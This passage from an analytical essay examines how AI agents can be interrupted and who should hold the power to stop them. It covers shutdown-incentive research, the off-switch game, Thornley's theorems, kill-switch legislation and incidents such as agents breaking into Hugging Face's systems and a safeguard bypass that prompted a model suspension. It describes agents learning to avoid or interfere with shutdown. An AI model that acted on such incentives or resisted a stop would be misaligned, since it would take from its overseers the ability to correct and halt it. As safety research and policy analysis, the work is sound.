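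The guidance's division of duties is weakest where the harm is hardest to undo. The party that controls the computing environment can restore a database, but a household's missed rent lies outside any such environment. The guidance also lets the deployer and the platform share the duty to reverse effects, so each could wait for the other to act unless their contract is more specific. The guidance is not binding, and the EU AI Act doesn't settle the matter either, because it requires a halt in a "safe state" without defining that term.

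### Systems that learn from being interrupted

The agent discussed so far does nothing to resist interruption. Some researchers study whether a system that learns or plans could come to avoid being stopped, even if nobody designed it to.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and reward. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Put simply, the outside job is now worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but has changed what it learns to do. A robot could learn to disable its off button by the same process.

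Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. If π(*a*) is the probability that the robot would choose action *a*, and π′(*a*) is the probability under the behaviour that the operator imposes, the robot takes the action with probability:

θ*I* × π′(*a*) + (1 − θ*I*) × π(*a*)

Here *I* indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ limits how often the interruption takes effect. θ starts below 1 and rises towards it, because a robot that people always stopped at the door would never learn what is on the other side. Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

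Some common learning methods, such as Q-learning, don't teach a system to avoid interruption. Suppose a robot at the warehouse door can go on, which is worth 10, or turn back, which is worth 2, and a person forces it to turn back half the time. Q-learning values the door by the best available next action, so it records 10. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually took, so its estimate averages about 6. If working inside is worth 7, the Sarsa robot will start to avoid the door and the Q-learning robot won't. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa fixes this by making it learn from the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed.

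*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can also be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, lists policy-gradient methods, a type of policy search, alongside Sarsa as not safely interruptible without modification. Developers train many current AI agents with policy-gradient methods. The results for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the system can get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption is a poor fit for an office whose errors can make people lose their homes.

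*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition of safe interruptibility to several agents that learn at the same time. Any agent can be made to obey an interruption, but the interruption may still change what the group learns to do together.

### The off-switch game

A system that plans ahead might avoid interruption without having experienced it. A robot can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off, so almost any goal gives it some reason to keep running. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

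In their model, a machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The machine's aim is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine defers to a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The machine gains 4 by leaving the switch working, because the person's decision gives it information it lacked.

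Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

The machine does better by deferring than by going ahead without asking, which is worth 4, only while the person's error rate *e* is below one third. Deferring is worth 5.6 if the person errs 20 per cent of the time, but 3.2 if the person errs 40 per cent of the time.

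Confidence also reduces the machine's incentive to defer. If the machine puts the probability of a good action at 0.95, acting immediately is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so deferring is better only if the person errs less than about 10 per cent of the time. A machine that is certain the action is good gains nothing by asking a perfect judge and loses by asking anyone who might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

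A fixed error rate is a simplification. In their own model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which favours the machine deferring to them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the machine's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

These results concern an idealised machine, and nobody has shown that the benefits agent makes similar calculations. Still, they are another reason to give overseers good information. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people supervising a programming agent failed to resolve 61 per cent of the silent defects. If the idealised machine expected its overseers to err at close to that rate, it would have no incentive to defer to them. The model also implies that developers should worry about systems that are confidently wrong, because they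 most need stopping and have the least incentive to allow it.

### Thornley's theorems

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the machine uncertain about what people want. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) looks at agents more generally and asks whether an agent can shut down when someone presses a button, avoid trying to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is difficult.

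*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the first theorem and its assumptions. The theorem assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, prefers a higher chance of a better result, and plans by working backwards from what it expects to do later. It also assumes that the agent cares only about results, so it has no objection to interfering with the shutdown button in itself. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown.

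For example, suppose an agent values continued operation at 100 and shutdown at 40. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press it, and interfering can lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the pressing | 10% | 94 |
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 70 |
| Cause the pressing | 90% | 46 |

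The agent chooses to prevent the button press. Only an agent that valued both outcomes equally would leave the button alone, and it is hard to build an agent that is competent at its work yet indifferent in every such case.

*The Shutdown Problem* shows that agents will often interfere with a shutdown even if they must give up something they value to do so, and that more patient agents will give up more. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit a day and values each day at 90 per cent of the day before. All its future work is then worth 10 units, so it would give up at most 10 to avoid a certain shutdown. At 99 per cent, it would give up as many as 100. Patience is useful in an agent that handles long projects, so developers can't simply remove it.

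### Replies to the theorems

Thorstad accepts the proof for the sake of argument but denies that it shows how an agent would respond to a request to stop. The request gives the agent evidence about the consequences of continuing. In the example above, suppose the agent takes the request as a sign that continuing might cause a disaster worth −1,000. If it puts the chance of disaster above about 5.5 per cent, continuing is worth less than the 40 it assigns to shutdown, so the agent now prefers to stop.

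A request to stop may also change what the agent prefers. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes would distinguish between continuing when nobody has objected and continuing after someone has asked it to stop. It would then no longer meet Thornley's condition that interfering with the button doesn't matter to it in itself.

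This reply shows that the theorem alone does not imply that dangerous agents would be unstoppable, but not that developers can reliably build agents that respond this way. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to be averse to interfering with the button. The first part of the reply also has the same weakness as the off-switch game. If the agent has learned that its overseers often raise false alarms, a request is only weak evidence of danger.

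Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar raise a similar worry with a different argument. As Thorstad describes it, training leaves many possible goals that would explain an agent's good behaviour so far. If these goals are equally likely, the agent probably has one that favours continuing to run in some unfamiliar situations. Thorstad objects that they are not equally likely, because current models apply what they have learned to new cases. An agent that has learned to honour stop requests in one office will probably do so in another. The objection is persuasive for familiar kinds of request, but less so for emergencies unlike anything in training.

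One proposed solution is to build agents that compare only courses of action that last equally long, so that they have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to do so almost perfectly and showed little tendency to prolong or shorten their own operation.

Thorstad objects that such agents give up useful work. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or press a button to extend the run and collect 2. An ordinary agent extends the run every time, while a neutral agent does so half the time and averages 1.5 coins. The loss grows with the reward. If the longer run offers 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5. The loss might be small for a benefits agent that has no need to extend its own operation, but it would be larger for an agent whose job includes keeping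 a service running.

### Stops that do not depend on the agent

In controlled tests, some models have interfered with attempts to stop them. Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophes, because the leading study involved no serious harm and clearer instructions removed much of the interference. Perez agrees that such tests show that models can interfere, but not how often they do. Both points are fair, but neither is a reason for an office to rely on its agent's cooperation when the office could put the stop control where the agent can't reach it.

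An agent can also obey too readily. Perez recounts how an agent shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger told it to. Something other than the agent should therefore check that a stop command comes from someone entitled to give it.

Cooperation still matters to how well a system halts. In 2023, Carey and Everitt proposed a stricter definition of a well-behaved agent. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), such an agent must obey shutdown commands and also ensure that people issue one whenever continuing would do more harm than good. In the benefits office, it would report the jump in refusals instead of waiting for someone to notice. The same paper describes the general problem of making agents cooperate with correction as still open.

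Even an agent that always obeys a stop command can leave work half finished. Perez describes a proposal by Benavoli and colleagues to rank the stop command above every other goal, so that no reward for finishing a task could outweigh it. This works only if the surrounding systems can handle the move to a safe state. An agent that stopped immediately would still leave 15 households with a letter but no payment.

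Orseau and Armstrong raise a related problem but do not solve it. If an agent knows that people will interrupt it at two o'clock every night, it should accept the interruption and prepare for it. The benefits agent would open no new claims after ten to two, finish the ones in progress and leave staff a list of anything incomplete.

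## Who should have the power to order a stop?

The overseer in the benefits office can pause that office's agent, but not the agents in a hundred other offices that might use the same faulty model. Someone with wider powers could stop them all, but a mistake by that person could also do much more damage.

### Overseer, deployer, provider, regulator or court

The possible holders of stop authority differ mostly in speed, reach and motive.

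| Holder | What they can stop | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | The agent in one office | Can act within minutes | May lack information or fear blame |
| Deployer | Every use of the agent in its own organisation | Knows the work and the people it affects | Has to deal with the backlog, while claimants suffer most of the harm from a fault |
| Provider | A model version for all its customers | Has the technical means and knows the model best | Loses revenue and reputation by stopping |
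| Regulator | Whatever the law allows, possibly many companies' systems | Has no product to protect | Depends on companies for evidence and for carrying out the order |
| Court | Whatever the parties to a case control | Hears both sides | Is slow, and needs someone to bring a case |

Perez argues that the legal authority to stop an AI agent, the technical means to do it and the knowledge of the danger often lie with different parties. The EU AI Act can widen this gap, because a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its legal provider. The company that trained the model may still run it, but no longer has a provider's duty to act when that system goes wrong.

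Some older industries divide the authority. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order one. The benefits office could similarly let any caseworker recommend a pause and require the overseer to respond within an hour.

Giving everyone the power to stop a machine does not ensure that anyone will stop it. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Perez recounts that riders passed the man for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

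How much evidence a stop needs depends on how far the fault extends. Suppose the delay from a one-day pause costs each of the benefits office's 8,000 daily claimants €5, or €40,000 in total. If the agent is misreading pay records, it wrongly refuses 400 households a day, and they lose €500 each, or €200,000 in total. A pause is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 20 per cent.

If a regulator stops the model in 100 such offices, the delay costs €4 million. If the fault is in the model itself, it does €20 million of harm a day, so the threshold is still 20 per cent. But if the fault comes from one office's data feed, the stop would prevent only €200,000 of harm. An overseer should therefore be able to act on a suspicion, while anyone who stops many offices at once needs evidence that they share the fault.

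Public authorities' existing powers vary widely. An American workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court to do it. The US Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order for up to 60 days if going to court is impractical. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. But the Act gives no public authority the power to use the stop button on a running system, and makes the deployer responsible for suspending its use.

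### What stopped harmful systems in practice

To find out who stops AI systems, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms that a non-profit organisation maintains. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of questions, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently answer the questions for the other 1,400. For each incident, the models read the database's summary and up to eight reports, then recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

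In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing the system later did not count as a stop. For example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall hit a small child in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The study classes this as no stop, although the mall took its robots out of service within days.

Institutions made 209 of the 241 stops that occurred, and built-in technical cutoffs made only 32. Private organisations made 76 of the institutional stops, for example when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because it was posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut off another 34 systems.

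This doesn't show that technical cutoffs work badly, because harms that a cutoff prevents are less likely to enter the database. Institutional stops can also come late, as when an Australian court set aside a debt from the automated Robodebt scheme after the government had abandoned the method behind it.

For the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez also asked what had been missing. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had set one up. What was usually missing was the legal or institutional authority to stop the system (506 incidents), and less often the technology (126). The split varied greatly with the type of harm and the system's autonomy:

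| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| **By type of harm** | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| **By autonomy** | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

For agentic systems, then, the more common problem was that nobody had built a suitable stop. But the 30 cases of missing technology involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, one other system and only six software agents, so they provide little evidence about the benefits agent, which is software and causes economic harm. Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent for non-agentic ones. Perez doesn't know whether this is because people are more cautious about autonomous machines or because the machines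 are more dangerous.

### How reliable the figures are

In about 80 per cent of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been possible in only 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here.

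Perez settled the disagreements by personal judgement and by rules fixed in advance, which decided the remaining doubtful cases against the article's thesis. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, so two models can evidently make the same mistake.

The finding that most incidents had no stop holds up well. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, with no correction by Perez, 83 per cent had none. But the finding covers only reported harms, and nobody knows what fraction of all AI incidents are reported.

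The figure of 506 is much less secure because it depends on how the study classified deepfakes. When AI-generated content caused harm by spreading through platforms, the missing element automatically counted as legal under the coding rules. Perez argues that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content, but the gap could equally be called technical, because software cannot reliably screen such content in advance. Both models cited this coding rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases counted as technical, the share of legal gaps would fall from 80 per cent to about 41. Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this choice.

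The result for agentic systems depends less on the deepfake rule, but it is based on only 35 incidents and the least reliable of the classifications. Still, it suggests that a law naming an official to order stops should also require companies to build a way to carry out the order.

### The case for a public emergency power

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would apply to developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue. They would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. After a serious incident, as defined in the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response.

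The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. The bill also requires the company to preserve the model and its operating data when it carries out a stop, so that investigators can find out what happened.

*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, makes the sponsor's case, citing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems and moved around the internet unchecked for four days. Companies can't always be relied on to interrupt their own products, and a victim can usually protect only itself. An emergency may also require several companies to act at once. When the Conficker worm spread across the internet from 2008, security companies and domain registries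 formed a voluntary coalition to contain it. A participant quoted by Perez said the coalition could not force its members to do anything because they would have quit.

The bill would have been of little use during the Hugging Face attack, because the source was still unknown. A legal power doesn't supply the information that, as Feldgoise and colleagues stress, an emergency order needs: where an incident comes from, who controls the relevant stop and how to contact them.

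American proposals have not got far:

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require the means to stop a system and let the Secretary order their use | In a House subcommittee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Require a kill switch | Blocked in the Senate in September 2026; a House bill of the same name followed on 24 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have a federal agency write standards for controlling AI agents | Introduced in the House on 15 September 2026 |
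| California's S.B. 1047 | Require developers to be able to shut down a model fully | Vetoed by the governor in September 2024 |
| California's PAUSE Act | Silence a companion chatbot after repeated signs that a user is in crisis, until a person has reviewed the case | Not enacted |

None of the three federal bills is law. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) dates the two House bills to September. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy tried to advance the Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. A single objection defeats such a request, so its failure doesn't show how most senators would vote. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described kill-switch requirements as proposals.

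The opinion piece *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (Santa Monica Daily Press, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order in September 2026 to introduce independent AI audits sooner and develop a verified kill switch for the most advanced systems. The state would still have to decide who may use the switch. California's law on advanced models requires developers to report critical safety incidents but gives no official the power to interrupt a model.

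Perez proposes a broader emergency power than the Kill Switch Act. It would cover cloud companies, services that host models and the gateways that connect agents to their tools. It would also allow an order before any harm occurred, if serious harm was imminent. But each order would have to name the activity to stop, give reasons, limit the disruption to other users and expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that the order was necessary. Before anyone deployed a system, the companies involved would agree on a plan for stopping it.

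Perez would also give more weight to what deployers know. If a deployer sent the authority credible evidence of a serious fault, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a set deadline. For example, a benefits office that suspected that its model was harming claimants elsewhere could expect an answer.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government stopped a widely used AI model without any law designed for the purpose. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations could use it. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had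 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, Americans lost access too. By Perez's account, hundreds of millions of people used the service.

The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards but did not disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

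Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right. The bypass was real, since Anthropic later trained a filter to block it. Whether it justified an emergency stop depends on what users could do with Fable 5 that they could not do with other models, and the government published no evidence of this. Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the danger small.

The government began loosening its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June. Access to the models returned on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after the government validated the new filter.

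If the benefits agent had run on Fable 5, the office would have lost it for 12 working days, during which 96,000 claims would have arrived. At 15 minutes each, deciding them by hand would have taken 24,000 hours. The dispute did not concern housing claims, and a stop limited to the bypass would not have affected the office. But nobody could limit the stop that way until Anthropic had trained the filter.

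The order's legal basis was also makeshift. The order took the form of an export control, but it is unpublished and its exact legal basis is unknown. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. The government can also get companies to comply without an order. At its request, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest, although the company's agreement with the government was voluntary.

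### How regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation offers a more orderly precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, within days of the aircraft's second fatal crash. Nobody had yet established the cause, so the FAA, like the Commerce Department, was acting on preliminary evidence. But it used an emergency power that Congress had given it for such cases, and it published the order. It also had evidence from two crashes, whereas nobody had shown any harm from Fable 5.

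The order took effect at once, but it allowed aircraft already in the air to finish their flights. An equivalent order to a benefits office might let through payments that staff had already checked.

The FAA set no date for the aircraft's return. In November 2020, it lifted the grounding and specified what airlines had to do before each aircraft could fly again. The problem involved flight-control software and its interaction with a sensor and the pilots, so the remedy included new software and training. The return depended on proof that the danger was gone, and Perez finds no such procedure in AI law.

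The comparison also shows that a regulator may hesitate. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European regulator did so on 12 March, both before the FAA, which was the last of the main aviation regulators to act. Passengers elsewhere were safer because other authorities could decide for themselves.

A regulator doesn't always need to halt a system completely. In 2023, the American road safety regulator oversaw the recall of about two million Teslas because of their automated steering feature. Tesla sent the cars a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road.

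### The case against a public switch

The first danger is that officials will make mistakes, because they have to act before they know much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Officials who order a stop to an AI model can make the same mistake by assuming that every use is as dangerous as the one that went wrong.

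Judicial review did not prevent the damage. The department withdrew its drilling ban and issued a similar one, and an appeals court held that the first ruling did not cover the new ban. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI company that wins its case against a shutdown may similarly have lost its customers by then.

Governments could also abuse the power. An official able to switch off a company's main product could use the threat to punish a critic or help a rival, perhaps without issuing an order. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes the dilemma of a power that becomes a political or commercial weapon if too concentrated but is useless in an emergency if too widely spread. Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect, and the order against Fable 5 was secret even though it affected users around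 the world.

Supporters can answer that the government already has this kind of power through export law, so a statute with published criteria would be an improvement. That holds only if the new law also limits the existing powers. Otherwise an official could use whichever law had fewer safeguards.

A stop also harms people who depend on the system and have done nothing wrong. McEachran warns that a kill switch could disrupt organisations around the world and urges them to prepare for a shutdown. The danger grows as agents take over more essential work, because a hospital or bank may no longer have enough staff who can do that work without the agents.

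Finally, a switch that can stop a widely used model is an attractive target, because an attacker who gained control of it could disable thousands of organisations at once. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the Kill Switch Act on security grounds. A 2024 proposal would have built a stop into computer chips, which would work only while a regulator kept renewing their licence. Its authors warned that criminals might exploit the mechanism, Slashdot reported. People misuse even simple stops. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018.

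Checking who issued each stop order would make an attack harder, but a central switch would still be worth more to an attacker than a pause button in one office.

Some critics doubt that lawmakers have thought through what they are asking for. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Frazier also cites a poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused. Such worry may push Congress to pass a law before anyone has answered these questions.

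### Why the UK government refused

The UK government rejected a national kill switch in September 2026. Members of the House of Lords had called for one as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or someone developed it abroad (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

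Parliament had not yet voted on the proposal in mid-September, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026). Monitor adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thinks one country's switch would be largely ineffective unless providers and infrastructure companies cooperate. The government has separately declined to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 70 MPs and peers back that ban, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

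The government's argument is strong when the danger comes from abroad. If an agent running on foreign servers attacked British hospitals, blocking British users' access to its model would not stop the attack. The argument is much weaker for systems that British organisations use. If a benefits office in Leeds used an American model to decide claims, a British authority could order the office to stop using it, wherever the model ran.

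In June 2026, an American order took Fable 5 away from users everywhere. This partly supports the British government's position, since the country where a provider is based can do what Britain says it cannot. But it also counts against the government by showing that Britain is exposed to other governments' decisions. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the view that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology.

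### Matching the power to the harm

The case for a public emergency power is strongest when serious harm is imminent, many organisations are affected and no single company can or will end the harm. The case is weak for a fault like the misread pay records, because the overseer can stop it within minutes of noticing it, long before a regulator could establish what was wrong. Such faults are more common than emergencies, so a law that gave the regulator this power but left the overseer without a usable pause button would neglect the more common problem.

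Perez's conditions address some of the objections. Published reasons make abuse easier to detect, and an expiry date limits the harm from a mistaken order. The conditions give less protection to people who depend on the system, because even a short order interrupts their service. Perez would therefore require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service without AI.

The benefits office could prepare in the same way, whoever holds the power to stop its agent. At 15 minutes a claim, 50 trained caseworkers could decide 1,600 claims a day by hand. That is a fifth of the agent's work, but it could be enough to cover claims from the households closest to losing their homes.

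## Does supervision earn public trust in delegated decisions?

Claimants have no power to stop the benefits agent, and few will ever learn who does. Supporters of monitoring often say it will earn claimants' trust. People do say they want supervision, and they tend to find automated decisions more acceptable when a human is visibly involved. But there is little sign that their trust depends on how well the supervision works, and they may accept decisions almost as readily when the human role is token as when it is real.

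### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude towards a person, an institution or a machine, which is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2018) argues in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* that trust is valuable only when people place it in those who are honest, competent and reliable. If the benefits agent is wrongly refusing 400 households a day, more trust in it would do harm, because fewer of those households would appeal.

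O'Neill objects to polls that measure how much people trust something but not whether it deserves their trust. In a 2013 talk, O'Neill added that an institution can't rebuild trust by its own efforts, because trust is given by other people. The institution can only supply evidence that helps them decide whether to trust it.

Lee and See (2004) apply a similar idea to machines in *Trust in Automation*. They argue that people's trust in a machine should match what it can do, which they call calibration. People who trust a machine too much rely on it when they shouldn't, and people who trust it too little waste a useful tool. Trust should also depend on the case and change over time. A claimant with ordinary payslips might have good reason to trust the benefits agent, while one who has just received a redundancy payment might not, and either might need to reconsider after a model update.

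Lee and See were mainly concerned with operators, who can choose whether to rely on a machine. A claimant has no such choice because the office has already delegated the decision. Her trust matters later, when she decides whether to challenge the result. If she trusts the agent too much, she accepts a wrong refusal, but if she trusts it too little, she spends weeks appealing a correct one or never applies.

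The stated purpose of the EU AI Act is to promote trustworthy AI. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* that the legislators confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Under the Act, a system may go on sale if its remaining risks are acceptable, a judgement made largely by providers and experts. But trustworthiness comes in degrees, and people's trust in a public system also depends on what they think of the institution using it. Laux and colleagues doubt that the EU can produce trust this way, and warn that people may trust systems more or less than the systems deserve.

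In the benefits office, an assessor might accept a 2 per cent error rate, which means 160 wrong decisions out of 8,000 a day. A claimant who knows this could still distrust the office because it saves money whenever it refuses someone. A defender of the Act can fairly reply that a law needs a threshold for what may be sold, and that a threshold protects people whether or not they trust the product. But this doesn't justify calling every product that meets the threshold trustworthy.

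### Why a goal of sustaining trust can weaken monitoring

Monitoring brings failures to light, so an organisation that monitors well has more bad news to publish than one that barely looks. Suppose two benefits offices use the same agent, which gets 2 per cent of its decisions wrong. Over a month of 20 working days, the first office audits 100 decisions a day and the second audits five:

| | First office | Second office |
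|---|---|---|
| Decisions audited | 2,000 | 100 |
| Errors found, on average | 40 | 2 |
| Range in which the true error rate probably lies | 1.4% to 2.7% | 0.2% to 7% |

Claimants at the careful office have much better evidence about the agent than those at the second office, which can't rule out an error rate of 7 per cent, or 560 wrong decisions a day. But a newspaper that compared 40 errors with two would make the careful office look twenty times worse.

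Suppose a minister judges both managers by how many people say they trust the agent. Each manager could improve the score without lying, and without making the agent more reliable, by auditing less, describing a pause as maintenance or settling complaints privately.

People may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Many avoided the model even after seeing it outperform the human. An office that published only the agent's errors could therefore drive claimants towards caseworkers who make more errors. Publishing the caseworkers' error rate beside the agent's would give a fairer comparison, though staff might not welcome it.

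### What people say they want

Surveys show broad support for regulating AI, for appeals against its decisions and for a power to stop harmful products. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, questioned 3,513 people in the UK for *How Do People Feel about AI?* (2025). Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72 per cent chose laws and regulation, and 65 per cent chose clear procedures for appealing to a person against an AI's decision. Eighty-eight per cent said it was important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

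The same survey covered the use of AI to assess eligibility for welfare, a system much like the benefits agent. Concern about this use had risen to 59 per cent, from 44 per cent two years earlier.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, and 70 per cent thought regulation was necessary. About four in five said they would be more willing to trust a system with safeguards such as human oversight and checks on its reliability.

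People can agree to a safeguard in a survey without giving anything up, so questions that include a drawback are more informative. Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults in 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, and 80 per cent said yes. In the poll that Frazier cited in 2026, half of American adults wanted AI development paused. But slower development is a remote drawback for most people, and neither poll included a question about whether they would wait an extra day for a housing decision so that someone could check the day's refusals.

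Support for a power to stop AI systems also doesn't show what form that power should take. The 88 per cent in the British survey might want a regulator to ban one faulty product, a minister to hold a national switch, or both. The UK government rejected a national kill switch in September 2026, but it could still meet much of this demand by giving regulators power over systems in British organisations.

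The 2025 surveys also predate the agent incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed people's opinions.

### What people choose

In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66 per cent of employees who used AI at work admitted relying on its output without checking its accuracy. This suggests that people who tell a pollster they are wary of AI don't necessarily use it carefully, though the figure is self-reported and the true share may be higher or lower.

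The best-known experiment on control and choice is *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to predict students' standardised test scores, with a bonus for accuracy. Each participant first chose whether to use a statistical model's forecasts or rely entirely on their own. The researchers told everyone that the model was wrong by an average of 17.5 percentiles.

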